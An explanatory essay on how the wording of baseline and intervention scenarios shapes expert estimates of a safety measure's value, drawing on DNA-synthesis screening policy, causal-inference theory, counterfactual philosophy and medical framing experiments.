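# How the Wording of Counterfactual Scenarios Shapes Expert Estimates of Mitigation Value

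## What it means to estimate the value of a mitigation

A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, and its value is the amount of risk it removes. Governments, charities and companies estimate this value when deciding which precautions to pay for. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, they rely heavily on experts' probability estimates. For example, they might ask experts how much a law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders would reduce the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic.

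DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule, which is useful for ordinary research and, for a few sequences, for building a pathogen. Screening means comparing the sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, carried by the biotechnology news outlet GEN in 2026, is a call from life scientists and AI developers for US lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

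Suppose one expert estimates that the law would cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point, and another estimates a twentieth of a point. They may disagree about biology or about terrorists. They may also have pictured different scenarios, because the question leaves many details unspecified.

### The two futures

The effect of the law is the difference between two futures. The *baseline scenario* is the described future in which nobody takes the measure, and the *intervention scenario* is the one in which someone does. An expert has to picture both, and each involves more than whether the law exists.

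Screening would still exist in a future without the law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces it from a voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action in the United States, with parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. U.S. policy changed again on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a new policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who takes federal life-sciences money must now buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration could revise it. Two bills in Congress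 would close the gap.

An expert who estimates in December 2026 what such a law would do in 2028 therefore first has to judge whether the federal policy will take effect on schedule, and whether suppliers with both federal and private customers will screen everyone even though, as NTI notes, nothing requires them to. Each of these developments would put more screening into the baseline and leave less for the law to add.

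The intervention scenario needs the same care, because "a law" could mean a statute that works or one that nobody enforces. An expert can picture specific outcomes much better than "mandatory screening". *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 that show what a fuller description could contain. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

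Even so, the wording allows two readings. If the 90% refers only to companies that screen, the share that both screen and catch a dangerous order could be as low as 72%. These percentages also measure companies rather than orders. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so another target on the list may matter more than either percentage. It requires that a bad actor cannot easily find out which providers would let an order through.

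### Outcome, time span and scale

"A human-caused epidemic" also needs a definition. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) about an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. A follow-up survey, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, widened the outcome to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages. The median answer was 0.3% in both surveys, but the panels and dates differed, so the match does not show that adding the damages criterion had no effect.

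In the follow-up, "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. A screening law acts on people who order DNA, so it does little to stop a stored virus from escaping a laboratory. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The same law could remove a large share of that risk but only a small share of the risk from all human causes.

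Severity and time frame also vary. One forecasting question in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concerns a pathogen that kills more than 1% of all living humans within five years. That is roughly 80 million people, about 800 times the threshold of 100,000.

The *mitigation value* is the risk of a given outcome over a given time span in the baseline scenario, minus the same risk in the intervention scenario. For example, if the yearly risk were 1.0% without the law and 0.5% with it, the *absolute risk reduction* (the fall in percentage points) would be 0.5 points, and the *relative risk reduction* (the fall as a share of the baseline risk) would be 50%. A measure that increases the risk has a negative mitigation value.

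Several scales can carry the same result:

| Invented example | Without the law | With the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in one year | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Risk over ten years | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 points |
| Chances in 1,000, one year | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The ten-year row assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. The last row assumes at most one epidemic a year, with exactly 100,000 deaths. If an expert accepts those assumptions, the other three rows follow from their estimate in the first.

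The relative figure alone is a poor guide to spending. Halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 removes a hundred times as much probability as halving a threat of 1 in 100,000, yet both are reductions of 50%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments in which forecasters judge policies, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore recommend the absolute reduction. They divide it by the cost of the policy so that a funder can compare measures against quite different threats.

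The relative figure is still useful because experts can sometimes judge the relative reduction when they could only guess at the absolute one. A virologist, for example, may have a fair idea of what fraction of would-be attackers would need to order DNA but no idea how many would-be attackers there are.

"Baseline" has another meaning in some of this literature. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey by Williams and colleagues, the baseline risk is the forecast with no condition attached. That forecast already averages over futures with and without new safeguards, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each is. It is not the risk in a future without the measure, so subtracting from it does not give a mitigation value.

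### Why the numbers come from experts

Researchers test most medical treatments by giving the drug to one group and a placebo to another and counting the outcomes, rather than relying on opinion. Counting doesn't work here, partly because, as Righetti observes, bioterrorist attacks have historically been very rare and data on terrorism are sparse. In the invented example above, the chance of twenty years without an epidemic is 82% if the yearly risk is 1.0% and 90% if it is 0.5%. Twenty years without an epidemic after the law passed would therefore be almost no evidence that it had halved the risk.

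A longer record would not remove the other difficulty, which is that at most one of the two scenarios can happen. If Congress passes the law, nobody will see the same years without it. Karger and colleagues say bluntly of their own method that claims about what would have followed from a policy nobody adopted can never be checked against events.

Experiments can still inform part of the answer. Parry and colleagues report on a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while the others also had mid-2025 large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In the internet-only group, 6.6% finished all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with LLMs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

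The trial is good evidence about how novices perform in the lab. Using it to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic also requires judgements about things it did not measure, such as how many people want to cause one and whether they would get caught. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters before they saw the result, and the middle half gave risks between 0.005% and 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

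Such numbers can be worth having even when they span a range of two hundred to one. Righetti records a long dispute over whether quantitative risk assessment suits terrorism at all, and some of the specialists in that dispute want numbers only alongside a qualitative account of the threat. Their worry is reasonable, and so wide a range does not ease it. But even without an estimate, a regulator has to decide whether to require screening and a funder has to choose between screening and something else, and either choice implies some view of how much risk screening removes. A stated number at least lets other people see that view and argue with it.

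So the practical course is *elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people. The expert cannot look up the answer and must work from a description of two futures.

### Different futures and different words

There are two ways to ask about a future in which the law exists. A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome given that some condition turns out to be true, however it came about. A *causal forecast* is the probability of the outcome if someone brings the condition about, with its earlier causes left as they are. Suppose Congress would pass a screening law only after a narrowly averted attack. The law's passage would then be evidence that attackers were active, so an expert who believes the law helps could rightly give a higher risk for a future with it than for one without it. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause of the measure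 and the harm links the two even where the measure does not affect the harm. Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax that looks useless because governments adopt it only once Florida is under water. They propose asking what would happen if someone implemented the policy immediately, with all else constant. No legislature could do that, but the question separates the policy's effects from the circumstances that would bring it about. Estimating mitigation value to guide action therefore requires a causal forecast.

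The carbon-tax case is an example of a *specification difference*, a gap between answers that arises because two wordings describe different futures. A survey on AI policy, for instance, might describe its baseline either as "no new AI rules" or as "current trends continue". If legislatures have been adding rules every year, the second baseline includes new rules and the first does not. An expert who gives a higher risk under the first may therefore be consistent.

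The estimated value of a DNA screening law depends on the baseline. Hopkins describes a trend in screening from voluntary practice towards legislation. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% if no new law passes, 0.7% if current trends continue and 0.5% under the law. The law then reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points against the first baseline and 0.2 against the second, and both answers are correct. A reader could even take "current trends continue" to include the law itself, in which case the two futures are the same and the law's estimated value is zero.

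A *wording artifact* is a gap between answers to two wordings that describe the same futures. For example, "90% avoid harm" and "10% are harmed" describe the same futures if the group and the harm are the same in both. If an expert values a safeguard more highly after reading the first sentence than after reading the second, no difference in the futures described can explain the gap, and at most one of the two valuations can be right.

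One can tell the two apart by looking for a possible course of events that fits one description but not the other. A year in which Congress passes an AI law fits "current trends continue", at least on one reading, but not "no new AI rules". Any course of events that fits "90% avoid harm" also fits "10% are harmed".

The test is harder to apply when a phrase is vague. When two experts read "strong safeguards", one may picture a filter that stops most misuse and the other a filter that stops nearly all of it, so they would be valuing different measures. A gap between two survey versions can also have both causes, if the second version changes both a fact about the future and how the question expresses the risk. The size of such a gap does not show how much of it comes from the changed fact.

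## Why differently worded scenarios can have different correct answers

If two wordings specify different scenarios, even an expert who never made a reasoning mistake would give different answers. The differences between the scenarios can be large, and they can be hard to notice when the wordings sound alike.

### Observing a law and imposing one

A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone pushed the needle down by hand. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a reissue of a 1994 paper, uses the barometer to point out a gap in ordinary probability theory. The theory's rule for revising beliefs after an observation gives the same result whether the weather or a hand moved the needle. Pearl therefore adds a second kind of conditioning. P(H | L) is the conditional forecast of H given L, and P(H | do(L)) is the causal forecast of H when someone brings L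 about.

In the following invented example they are far apart. Let S be a shock, such as a narrowly averted attack, L a safety law and H a serious harm. A shock has a probability of 0.1. The legislature passes the law with probability 0.5 after a shock and 0.05 otherwise. Without the law, the harm has a probability of 0.4 after a shock and 0.04 otherwise, and the law cuts each of these by a quarter. That leaves four courses of events:

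| Course of events | Probability | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, law | 5.0% | 30% |
| Shock, no law | 5.0% | 40% |
| No shock, law | 4.5% | 3% |
| No shock, no law | 85.5% | 4% |

To find P(H | L), the expert keeps the two rows in which the law passes, which together have a probability of 9.5%, and works out what share of that probability ends in harm:

P(H | L) = (0.050 × 0.30 + 0.045 × 0.03) ÷ 0.095 = 17.2%

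The same steps for the rows without the law give:

P(H | not L) = (0.050 × 0.40 + 0.855 × 0.04) ÷ 0.905 = 6.0%

Harm is almost three times as likely in futures with the law as in futures without it, even though the law reduces the risk whether or not there has been a shock. This is because shocks are dangerous and this legislature acts mostly after them. Learning that the law has passed therefore raises the probability of a shock from 10% to 53%. An insurer that knew only that the law had passed should base its premiums on the 17.2% probability of harm in futures with the law.

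A legislator deciding how to vote needs a different calculation, because voting for the law does not cause a shock. If someone imposes or withholds the law whatever has happened, shocks keep their probability of 0.1:

P(H | do(L)) = 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 5.7%

P(H | do(not L)) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 7.6%

The mitigation value is 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting the conditional forecasts instead would give minus 11.2 points and make a useful law look very harmful.

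Statisticians call this adjusting for S. The expert works out the law's effect separately for futures with and without a shock, here 10 points and 1 point, and then averages the two using the ordinary probability of a shock: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. This is justified because each row's probability in the table is the probability of its history (shock or no shock) times the probability that the legislature then acts as it does. Once someone imposes the law, how the legislature usually acts no longer matters, so Pearl's rule is to delete the factor that describes how the law ordinarily comes about and leave every other factor unchanged.

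In the table, conditioning on the law discards the rows without it, which hold 90.5% of the probability, and scales up the remaining 9.5%, more than half of which follows a shock. Imposing the law instead moves the probability of each no-law row to the law row with the same history, so "shock, law" ends up with 10% and "no shock, law" with 90%. As Pearl notes, the philosopher David Lewis studied a general version of this operation, called "imaging", which moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the possibilities closest to it. Deciding which possibilities count as closest is itself difficult.

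Adjustment assumes that the law works equally well whether a legislature passes it or someone imposes it, but a law that follows an attack may attract more money and cooperation. Adjustment also requires the expert not to hold fixed anything that the law itself changes. For example, holding fixed the number of dangerous orders that DNA suppliers fill would exclude the mechanism by which a screening law reduces risk.

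The conditional and causal forecasts are the same if whatever leads to the law is connected with the harm only through the law, as when a legislature decides by tossing a coin, but this is seldom true of policy. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, another reissue of work from the 1990s, complain that economists often estimate a policy's effects from what happened when governments adopted it before, as if those governments had not been reacting to economic indicators and political pressure.

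Even two causal questions about the same law can have different correct answers. In the example, the overall probability of the harm is 7.1% if the legislature acts as it usually does. An activist with the power to impose the law would lower that to 5.7%, a reduction of 1.4 percentage points. The reduction is 1.9 points if we instead compare having the law with not having it. The activist's effect is smaller because the legislature would sometimes have passed the law anyway.

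English grammar only partly settles which question an expert should answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true given that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is false unless there was a second assassin in reserve. For past events, then, the verb form can distinguish learning that something happened from changing what happened. Linguists and philosophers still disagree about how to classify conditionals about the future. A survey writer can't count on experts to agree on whether "if Congress passes the law" and "if Congress were to pass the law" mean different things. An AI system asked about the risk "if the labs pause training" has to resolve the same ambiguity, since the labs might pause because something had frightened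 them.

A published forecast can also change what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses forecasts that influence the condition they are about, and distinguishes accuracy about conditions that can still occur from accuracy about conditions that no longer can. If legislators mistook the 17.2% for the effect of the law, they would vote the law down, and nobody could compare the figure with events.

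### What the expert already knows about this world

The 1.9-point figure is an average over years with and without a shock. Imposing the law is worth 10 points if everyone can see that there has been a shock, and 1 point if everyone can see that there has not. All three figures are correct causal forecasts, and they differ only in what the expert knows about the year.

That knowledge can be indirect. Suppose the security services tell the legislature, but not the public, about averted attacks, and the legislature has just voted the law down. The vote is evidence against a shock and lowers its probability from 10% to 5.5%. Overruling the legislature and imposing the law would then be worth about 1.5 points (0.055 × 10 + 0.945 × 1).

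Balke and Pearl give a general procedure for such cases. We first use everything observed to update our beliefs about the background causes, then replace the mechanism that ordinarily determines the measure with the value we want to consider, and finally work out the consequences. In their example, a captain signals a firing squad to shoot, a rifleman called Bob fires along with the others, and the prisoner dies. To work out whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had held his fire, we first infer from Bob's shot that the captain gave the signal. We then cut the link between the signal and Bob's rifle and set Bob to "does not fire". The signal still stands, so the other riflemen shoot and the prisoner still dies. It is tempting but wrong to reason that if Bob had not fired, there would have been no signal.

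The firing squad example is about the past, but safety measures are usually about the future. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, ask when it makes sense to use knowledge of a particular case to predict its future. In their example, a school must decide which students to tutor, and unmeasured factors, such as encouragement from parents, affect the test results. An *interventional estimate* uses only what the school has measured about each student and treats the unmeasured factors as a fresh draw from the general population. A *forward-looking counterfactual* infers each student's unmeasured factors from last year's result and assumes that they will persist.

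The two can disagree even in a tiny case. Bynum and colleagues describe four units. If we think of the units as students and the treatment as tutoring, each student's score is the sum of a group characteristic, one point for tutoring, and a hidden factor that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Two students who weren't tutored have a group characteristic of 0 and scored 1 and 2, so their hidden factors must have been 1 and 2. If those factors stay the same next year, tutoring would raise their scores to 2 and 3. If each student draws a new hidden factor next year, the best estimate with tutoring is an average of 2 for both, and last year's scores don't improve that estimate.

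Bynum and colleagues conclude that the forward-looking counterfactual suits hidden factors that stay the same over time and misleads when they change a great deal. A known group with the intention and money to cause an epidemic might well still exist in 2028, but good luck in one quiet year does not make later years safer. Two experts who agree about how well a screening law works could therefore value it differently because one treats 2028 as a typical year and the other expects the conditions that intelligence reports describe in 2026 to continue.

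### When a measure could mean several things

So far we have treated "the law" as a single thing with a single effect. Epidemiologists have argued for years about supposed causes that are not. The Harvard epidemiologists M. A. Hernán and S. L. Taubman looked at studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes by comparing people with different body mass indexes (BMI, or weight adjusted for height). They objected that a person could reach a BMI of 20 through exercise or through liposuction, which would affect lifespan differently. Observing people's BMI does not settle which of these a study is about. In a passage quoted by *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, they called the outcome "when assigned to a BMI of 20" too vague a concept, and any comparison that includes it ill defined. Hernán lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that are often taken for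 granted but that one side in the debate does not consider good scientific questions.

The same difficulty arises when a scenario describes a safety measure by its result. "Suppose 90% of DNA suppliers catch dangerous orders" describes a state of the world, as a BMI of 20 does. A government could bring it about by giving free screening software to small suppliers. It could also impose costs that drove small suppliers out of business. Some laboratories might then buy machines to make DNA themselves, and no supplier would see those orders. The risk of an epidemic could easily differ between these two futures, even though 90% of suppliers catch dangerous orders in both.

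In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects the conclusion that such effects are undefined. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean the smallest change that would set obesity to x while leaving everything else intact, including diet and exercise. The effect of that change, he argues, is a fact about the body whether or not any doctor can make the change. He compares obesity with smoking. A government can ban cigarette advertising, but no available law can simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself because it holds across cultures, unlike the effect of an advertising ban, and because it bears on many policies. For example, taxing cigarettes to prevent cancer would be pointless if smoking had no effect on cancer.

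This is a good reason for scientists to study states, but it is less help to someone who has to value a particular measure. Pearl reports an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that policymakers generally want to know what would happen if the policy were really put in place, including whatever else it would disturb. He replies that his methods can handle that question too, provided that the model describes the whole intervention. The two therefore largely agree on the practical point that an expert valuing a law needs a description of the law.

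*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary that defends the requirement of well-defined interventions, argues that an intervention must be specific but need not be one that people could carry out today. It makes an exception for studies meant to guide imminent policy decisions, where feasibility does matter, and many valuations of safety measures are of that kind. In *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined. No description will ever be complete, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* suggests how much detail is enough in its account of what epidemiologists call consistency. People may receive different versions of an exposure so long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect. By that standard, a scenario need not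 specify which federal department runs a screening scheme unless one department would run it much worse than another.

When versions of a measure differ in effect, a vague question about it has no single correct answer. Pearl's example is the instruction to paint a wall "red or blue", which yields a range of values. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% without a screening law, and that a well-enforced law would remove 60% of it and a poorly enforced law 20%. "A screening law" would then reduce the risk by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on enforcement. An expert can turn this range into one number only by assigning probabilities to the versions. An expert who thinks good and poor enforcement are equally likely will answer 0.4 points, and one with more faith in the regulator will give a higher number, even if they agree about what screening can and can't do.

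Those probabilities can also reintroduce confounding. If legislatures pass strict laws after attacks and weak ones at other times, the mix of strict and weak laws depends on how often attacks occur. An expert who imagines the law being imposed without an attack still has to decide whether it is the strict version or the weak one.

### What else changes along with the measure

Even with a precise description of the law, an expert still has to imagine how it came about. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, starts by observing that counterfactuals are vague on this point. For example, one could say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either claim is right in some conversations, depending on whether one moves only Caesar into the twentieth century or his army's equipment too.

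In Lewis's more useful example, two friends, Jim and Jack, quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so it seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument *backtracking*, which means reasoning from a supposed change in the present to a different past that would explain it. He thinks people can follow such an argument, and even rightly accept it for a moment, but soon return to the ordinary reading, in which the quarrel took place and Jim somehow overcame his pride.

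An expert who backtracks about the law reasons that if Congress had passed it, an attack would probably have come first. Using the table of the shock and the law, the expert estimates a risk of 17.2%. On the ordinary reading, the past stays the same and Congress somehow passes the law anyway, so the risk is 5.7%. The philosophical and statistical distinctions lead to the same two numbers here, but may not in other cases.

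Lewis also observes that people switch to a backtracking reading when a speaker argues that way, because cooperative listeners adopt the reading that gives the speaker a chance of being right. Scenario writers can prompt this switch unintentionally. A survey writer might introduce a law with "after a serious incident, Congress passes..." to make the scenario believable, but in doing so has also told the expert to imagine a more dangerous world. If the baseline scenario contains no incident, the difference between the two estimates combines the effect of the law with the effect of the incident.

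The ordinary reading needs its own rules about which imagined world counts as closest to the real one. Kit Fine, another philosopher, had objected to defining closeness by overall similarity. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails in the wire is far more like the real world than one in ruins, so the similarity definition appears to make the claim false. Lewis replied that everyday impressions of similarity are the wrong standard. His first priority is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, his second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and his third is to avoid even small breaches. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. On these priorities, the closest world matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon acts, when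 a few extra neurons fire in his brain, and events then follow the laws of nature.

When an expert values a safety measure, the natural course of events includes people's reactions to it. In the all-else-constant condition that Karger and colleagues propose, "all else" has to mean the causes that come before the measure, and the expert should let everything after it unfold. If a screening law raised prices and sent some buyers to suppliers abroad, for example, their move would be part of the law's effect. Taking the condition to mean that nothing except the policy may ever differ would repeat the problem in the fizzling wire example.

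Even so, Lewis does not hold the past entirely fixed. He allows a short transition in which the imagined world departs from the real one, because otherwise a match lying a foot from the matchbox would have to cover that distance instantly. He also accepts that there may be no fact about exactly how the transition would go. This hardly matters when the imagined change is a person pressing a button, but a federal law needs a longer transition. It could pass because three senators changed their minds, or because a different party won the election and also doubled the public health budget. An expert who imagines the election will give a lower risk in the intervention scenario, and part of the reduction will be due to the larger budget.

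### Measures that overlap

That budget is one example of how a measure's value depends on what else is in place. Suppose the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 1.0%. DNA screening would remove 60% of that risk, and model safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop an AI model from helping to build a weapon, would remove 50%. The two act independently, so each removes the same share of whatever risk the other leaves.

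| Measures in force | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| Screening only | 0.4% |
| Safeguards only | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.2% |

Safeguards are worth 0.5 points on their own and 0.2 points if screening is already in force. Screening is worth 0.6 points on its own and 0.3 points if safeguards are already in force. Together the measures remove 0.8 points. But if two teams of experts each valued one measure against a world with neither, the values would add up to 1.1 points, more than the entire risk.

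The double counting comes from attacks that either measure would have stopped. Of the 1.0%, only screening would stop 0.3 points, only safeguards would stop 0.2, either one would stop another 0.3, and neither would stop the remaining 0.2. The 0.3 that either one would stop counts toward whichever measure comes first.

Independence is a strong assumption here. The attackers who get past screening may be the skilled ones, who need the least help from an AI model. If safeguards stopped only attacks that screening would have stopped anyway, they would be worth nothing once screening was in force. If the two measures overlapped as little as the percentages permit, safeguards would still be worth 0.4 points. The two standalone values are the same in every case, so an expert cannot work out from them alone what the second measure would add.

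A *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the joint effect by averaging over the orders in which the measures could arrive. With two measures there are two orders:

Safeguards: (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 points

Screening: (0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.45 points

Each measure's share is what only it would stop plus half of the shared 0.3 points, and the shares add up to the 0.8 points that the measures remove together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) recommends this method because factors that contribute equally get equal credit and the credits sum to the total.

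Averaging the two orders is a fair enough way to share credit, but nobody choosing a measure faces that average. A government that already requires screening would gain 0.2 points from safeguards, and one that has neither measure would gain 0.5, so the average of 0.35 is wrong for both. The United States, which has a partial federal screening policy, lies somewhere between the two. Averaging also gives every order equal weight, including those that are no longer possible.

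The shares also depend on which measures are listed. If the example included a third measure, such as better disease surveillance, that independently removed another 50% of the risk, the Shapley share of safeguards would fall from 0.35 points to about 0.28, although neither the safeguards nor anyone's opinion of them had changed. An organisation could therefore make its preferred measure look more valuable by leaving a competing measure off the list.

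Working with logarithms removes the dependence on order. The risk with both measures is 1.0% × 0.4 × 0.5, and logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each measure contributes the same amount whichever comes first. Screening accounts for 57% of the fall in log risk and safeguards for 43%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses this method to find which steps of a cyberattack account for the extra risk from AI, partly because ordinary Shapley values can give too little credit to an essential step by splitting the credit with other steps. However, the result describes relative risk reduction, so safeguards get the same score whether they remove 0.5 percentage points or 0.2.

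The choice of scenarios affects the log version too. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a SaferAI post about the same line of work, compares attackers who use no AI with attackers who use the best AI agents of late 2025. Most of the increase in their chance of success comes from privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions on a computer), and little comes from lateral movement (spreading to other machines). When the comparison is with a hypothetical AI that solves every task in the two benchmarks used, the contributions are much more even. A defender deciding which step to guard against would therefore reach a different answer from each comparison. SaferAI acknowledges that it simplifies by assuming that the risk factors are independent and that defences stay the same as AI improves. The second assumption excludes from the intervention scenario the kind of reaction that Lewis's ordinary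 reading would allow.

### What a scenario has to state

Someone else can use an expert's estimate as a mitigation value only if the descriptions of the baseline and intervention scenarios together specify the following.

- The outcome, the period and the scale, which must be the same in both scenarios: for instance, the probability that an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths begins in 2028.
- How the measure comes about. "Congress passes a screening law" leaves the expert to guess why. "A screening law takes effect on 1 January 2028, whether or not there has been an attack" does not.
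- What the measure consists of, including whom it covers, what it requires and how much money there is to enforce it. If the purpose is to value the law, the scenario should not also stipulate that the law catches 90% of dangerous orders, because how many it would catch is part of what the expert has to estimate.
- What happens in its place. The baseline scenario should say whether suppliers go on screening voluntarily and whether Congress might pass a similar law later.
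- What stays the same and what may respond. Events before the measure should match in the two scenarios as far as possible, and attackers, suppliers and regulators should be free to react after it.
- Which other measures are in force in both scenarios. A value for model safeguards means little until one knows whether there is screening.
- What the expert may treat as known, and as of what date. An expert who is to value the law for 2028 as a typical year should set aside a recent intelligence report, and one who is to value it for 2028 as it now looks should use the report, so far as the threat it describes is likely to last.

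## Experiments on how a probability or a risk reduction is expressed

Even if a survey writer specifies everything on that list, two experts who read the same descriptions of the same two futures could give different answers because one was asked for a percentage and the other for odds. That difference would be a wording artifact. Psychologists and medical researchers have looked for such artifacts by expressing the same facts in different ways.

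In most of the medical experiments, a doctor or patient reads a risk that somebody else has calculated and decides what to do about it. An expert who values a safety measure has to produce the number, and the evidence on how people do this comes mainly from members of the public. The results on reading risks still matter, because funders and regulators will read the expert's estimate and act on it.

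### Survival and mortality figures

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy, using data on patient outcomes after each. Some groups saw the probability of living and others saw the probability of dying. Surgery was substantially more attractive to people who saw the probability of living, and this was as true of the physicians as of the students and patients.

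*Puzzle surgery or radiation*, a teaching page that retells the experiment from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month. Only 50% chose it when they read that 10% die in the first month. Physicians work with such figures, and converting one version to the other takes only a simple subtraction.

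In the experiment, the wording carried no information about the operation, because the researchers decided who saw which version. Physicians could reasonably respond to the wording in a hospital, where a colleague who quotes survival figures may be hinting that the operation is a good idea.

Two other changes in the same experiment also made surgery more attractive, but their effects are harder to attribute to wording alone. The first was naming the treatments, which let a physician who learned that "treatment A" was surgery draw on everything else they knew about surgery. The second was giving life expectancy instead of the probability of being alive at various times. Life expectancy does not show how many patients die early, which matters more to some people than to others.

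Survival figures do not necessarily make every measure look better. Surgery carries an immediate risk of death, and mortality figures draw attention to it. A DNA screening law, by contrast, lowers a risk. If it cuts the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.0% to 0.5%, it also raises the chance of a year without one from 99.0% to 99.5%. The second description makes the law sound nearly pointless, so giving the risk of an epidemic probably makes the law look better.

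The effect is also not always large. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review, covers experiments in which Joslyn and colleagues varied whether a weather forecast was positive or negative, whether it used frequencies or probabilities, whether the probability was low or high, and how well the presentation matched the decision people had to make. The match with the decision mattered much more than the other three factors. For a funder comparing safety measures, the presentation that matches the decision is the amount of risk each measure removes, rather than the chance that nothing goes wrong.

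### Relative and absolute reductions

Doctors also respond to how a study expresses a drug's benefit. According to the study protocol *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk Reduction in systematic reviews*, clinicians in earlier experiments were more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the relative risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting the risk from 2% to 1%, or as preventing one premature death for every 100 patients treated. All three descriptions can apply to the same drug. The 100 in the last one is the *number needed to treat*, which is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction.

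But a clinician who reads only "50%" has to guess the baseline. One who guesses 10% is right to find the drug more impressive than one who knows it is 2%. Part of the gap could therefore be a specification difference by the test in the first section. Only a comparison in which everyone knows the baseline isolates the effect of the wording.

Patients react in much the same way as professionals. The protocol reports that they are more willing to start a cholesterol-lowering drug when they see its benefit as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, about a tool for teaching these measures, reports that both laypeople and healthcare professionals find relative reductions larger and more convincing. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a randomised trial about decisions to take statins, cites earlier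 systematic reviews in which people who saw a relative reduction perceived a larger effect and chose treatment more often than people who saw an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat.

The reviews also compared relative reductions with a plainer format, which gives the percentages of people who have the outcome with and without the treatment. When readers also had the baseline risk, they judged the effect more accurately from the two percentages than from a relative reduction. A mitigation value can be reported the same way, by giving the risks in the intervention and baseline scenarios.

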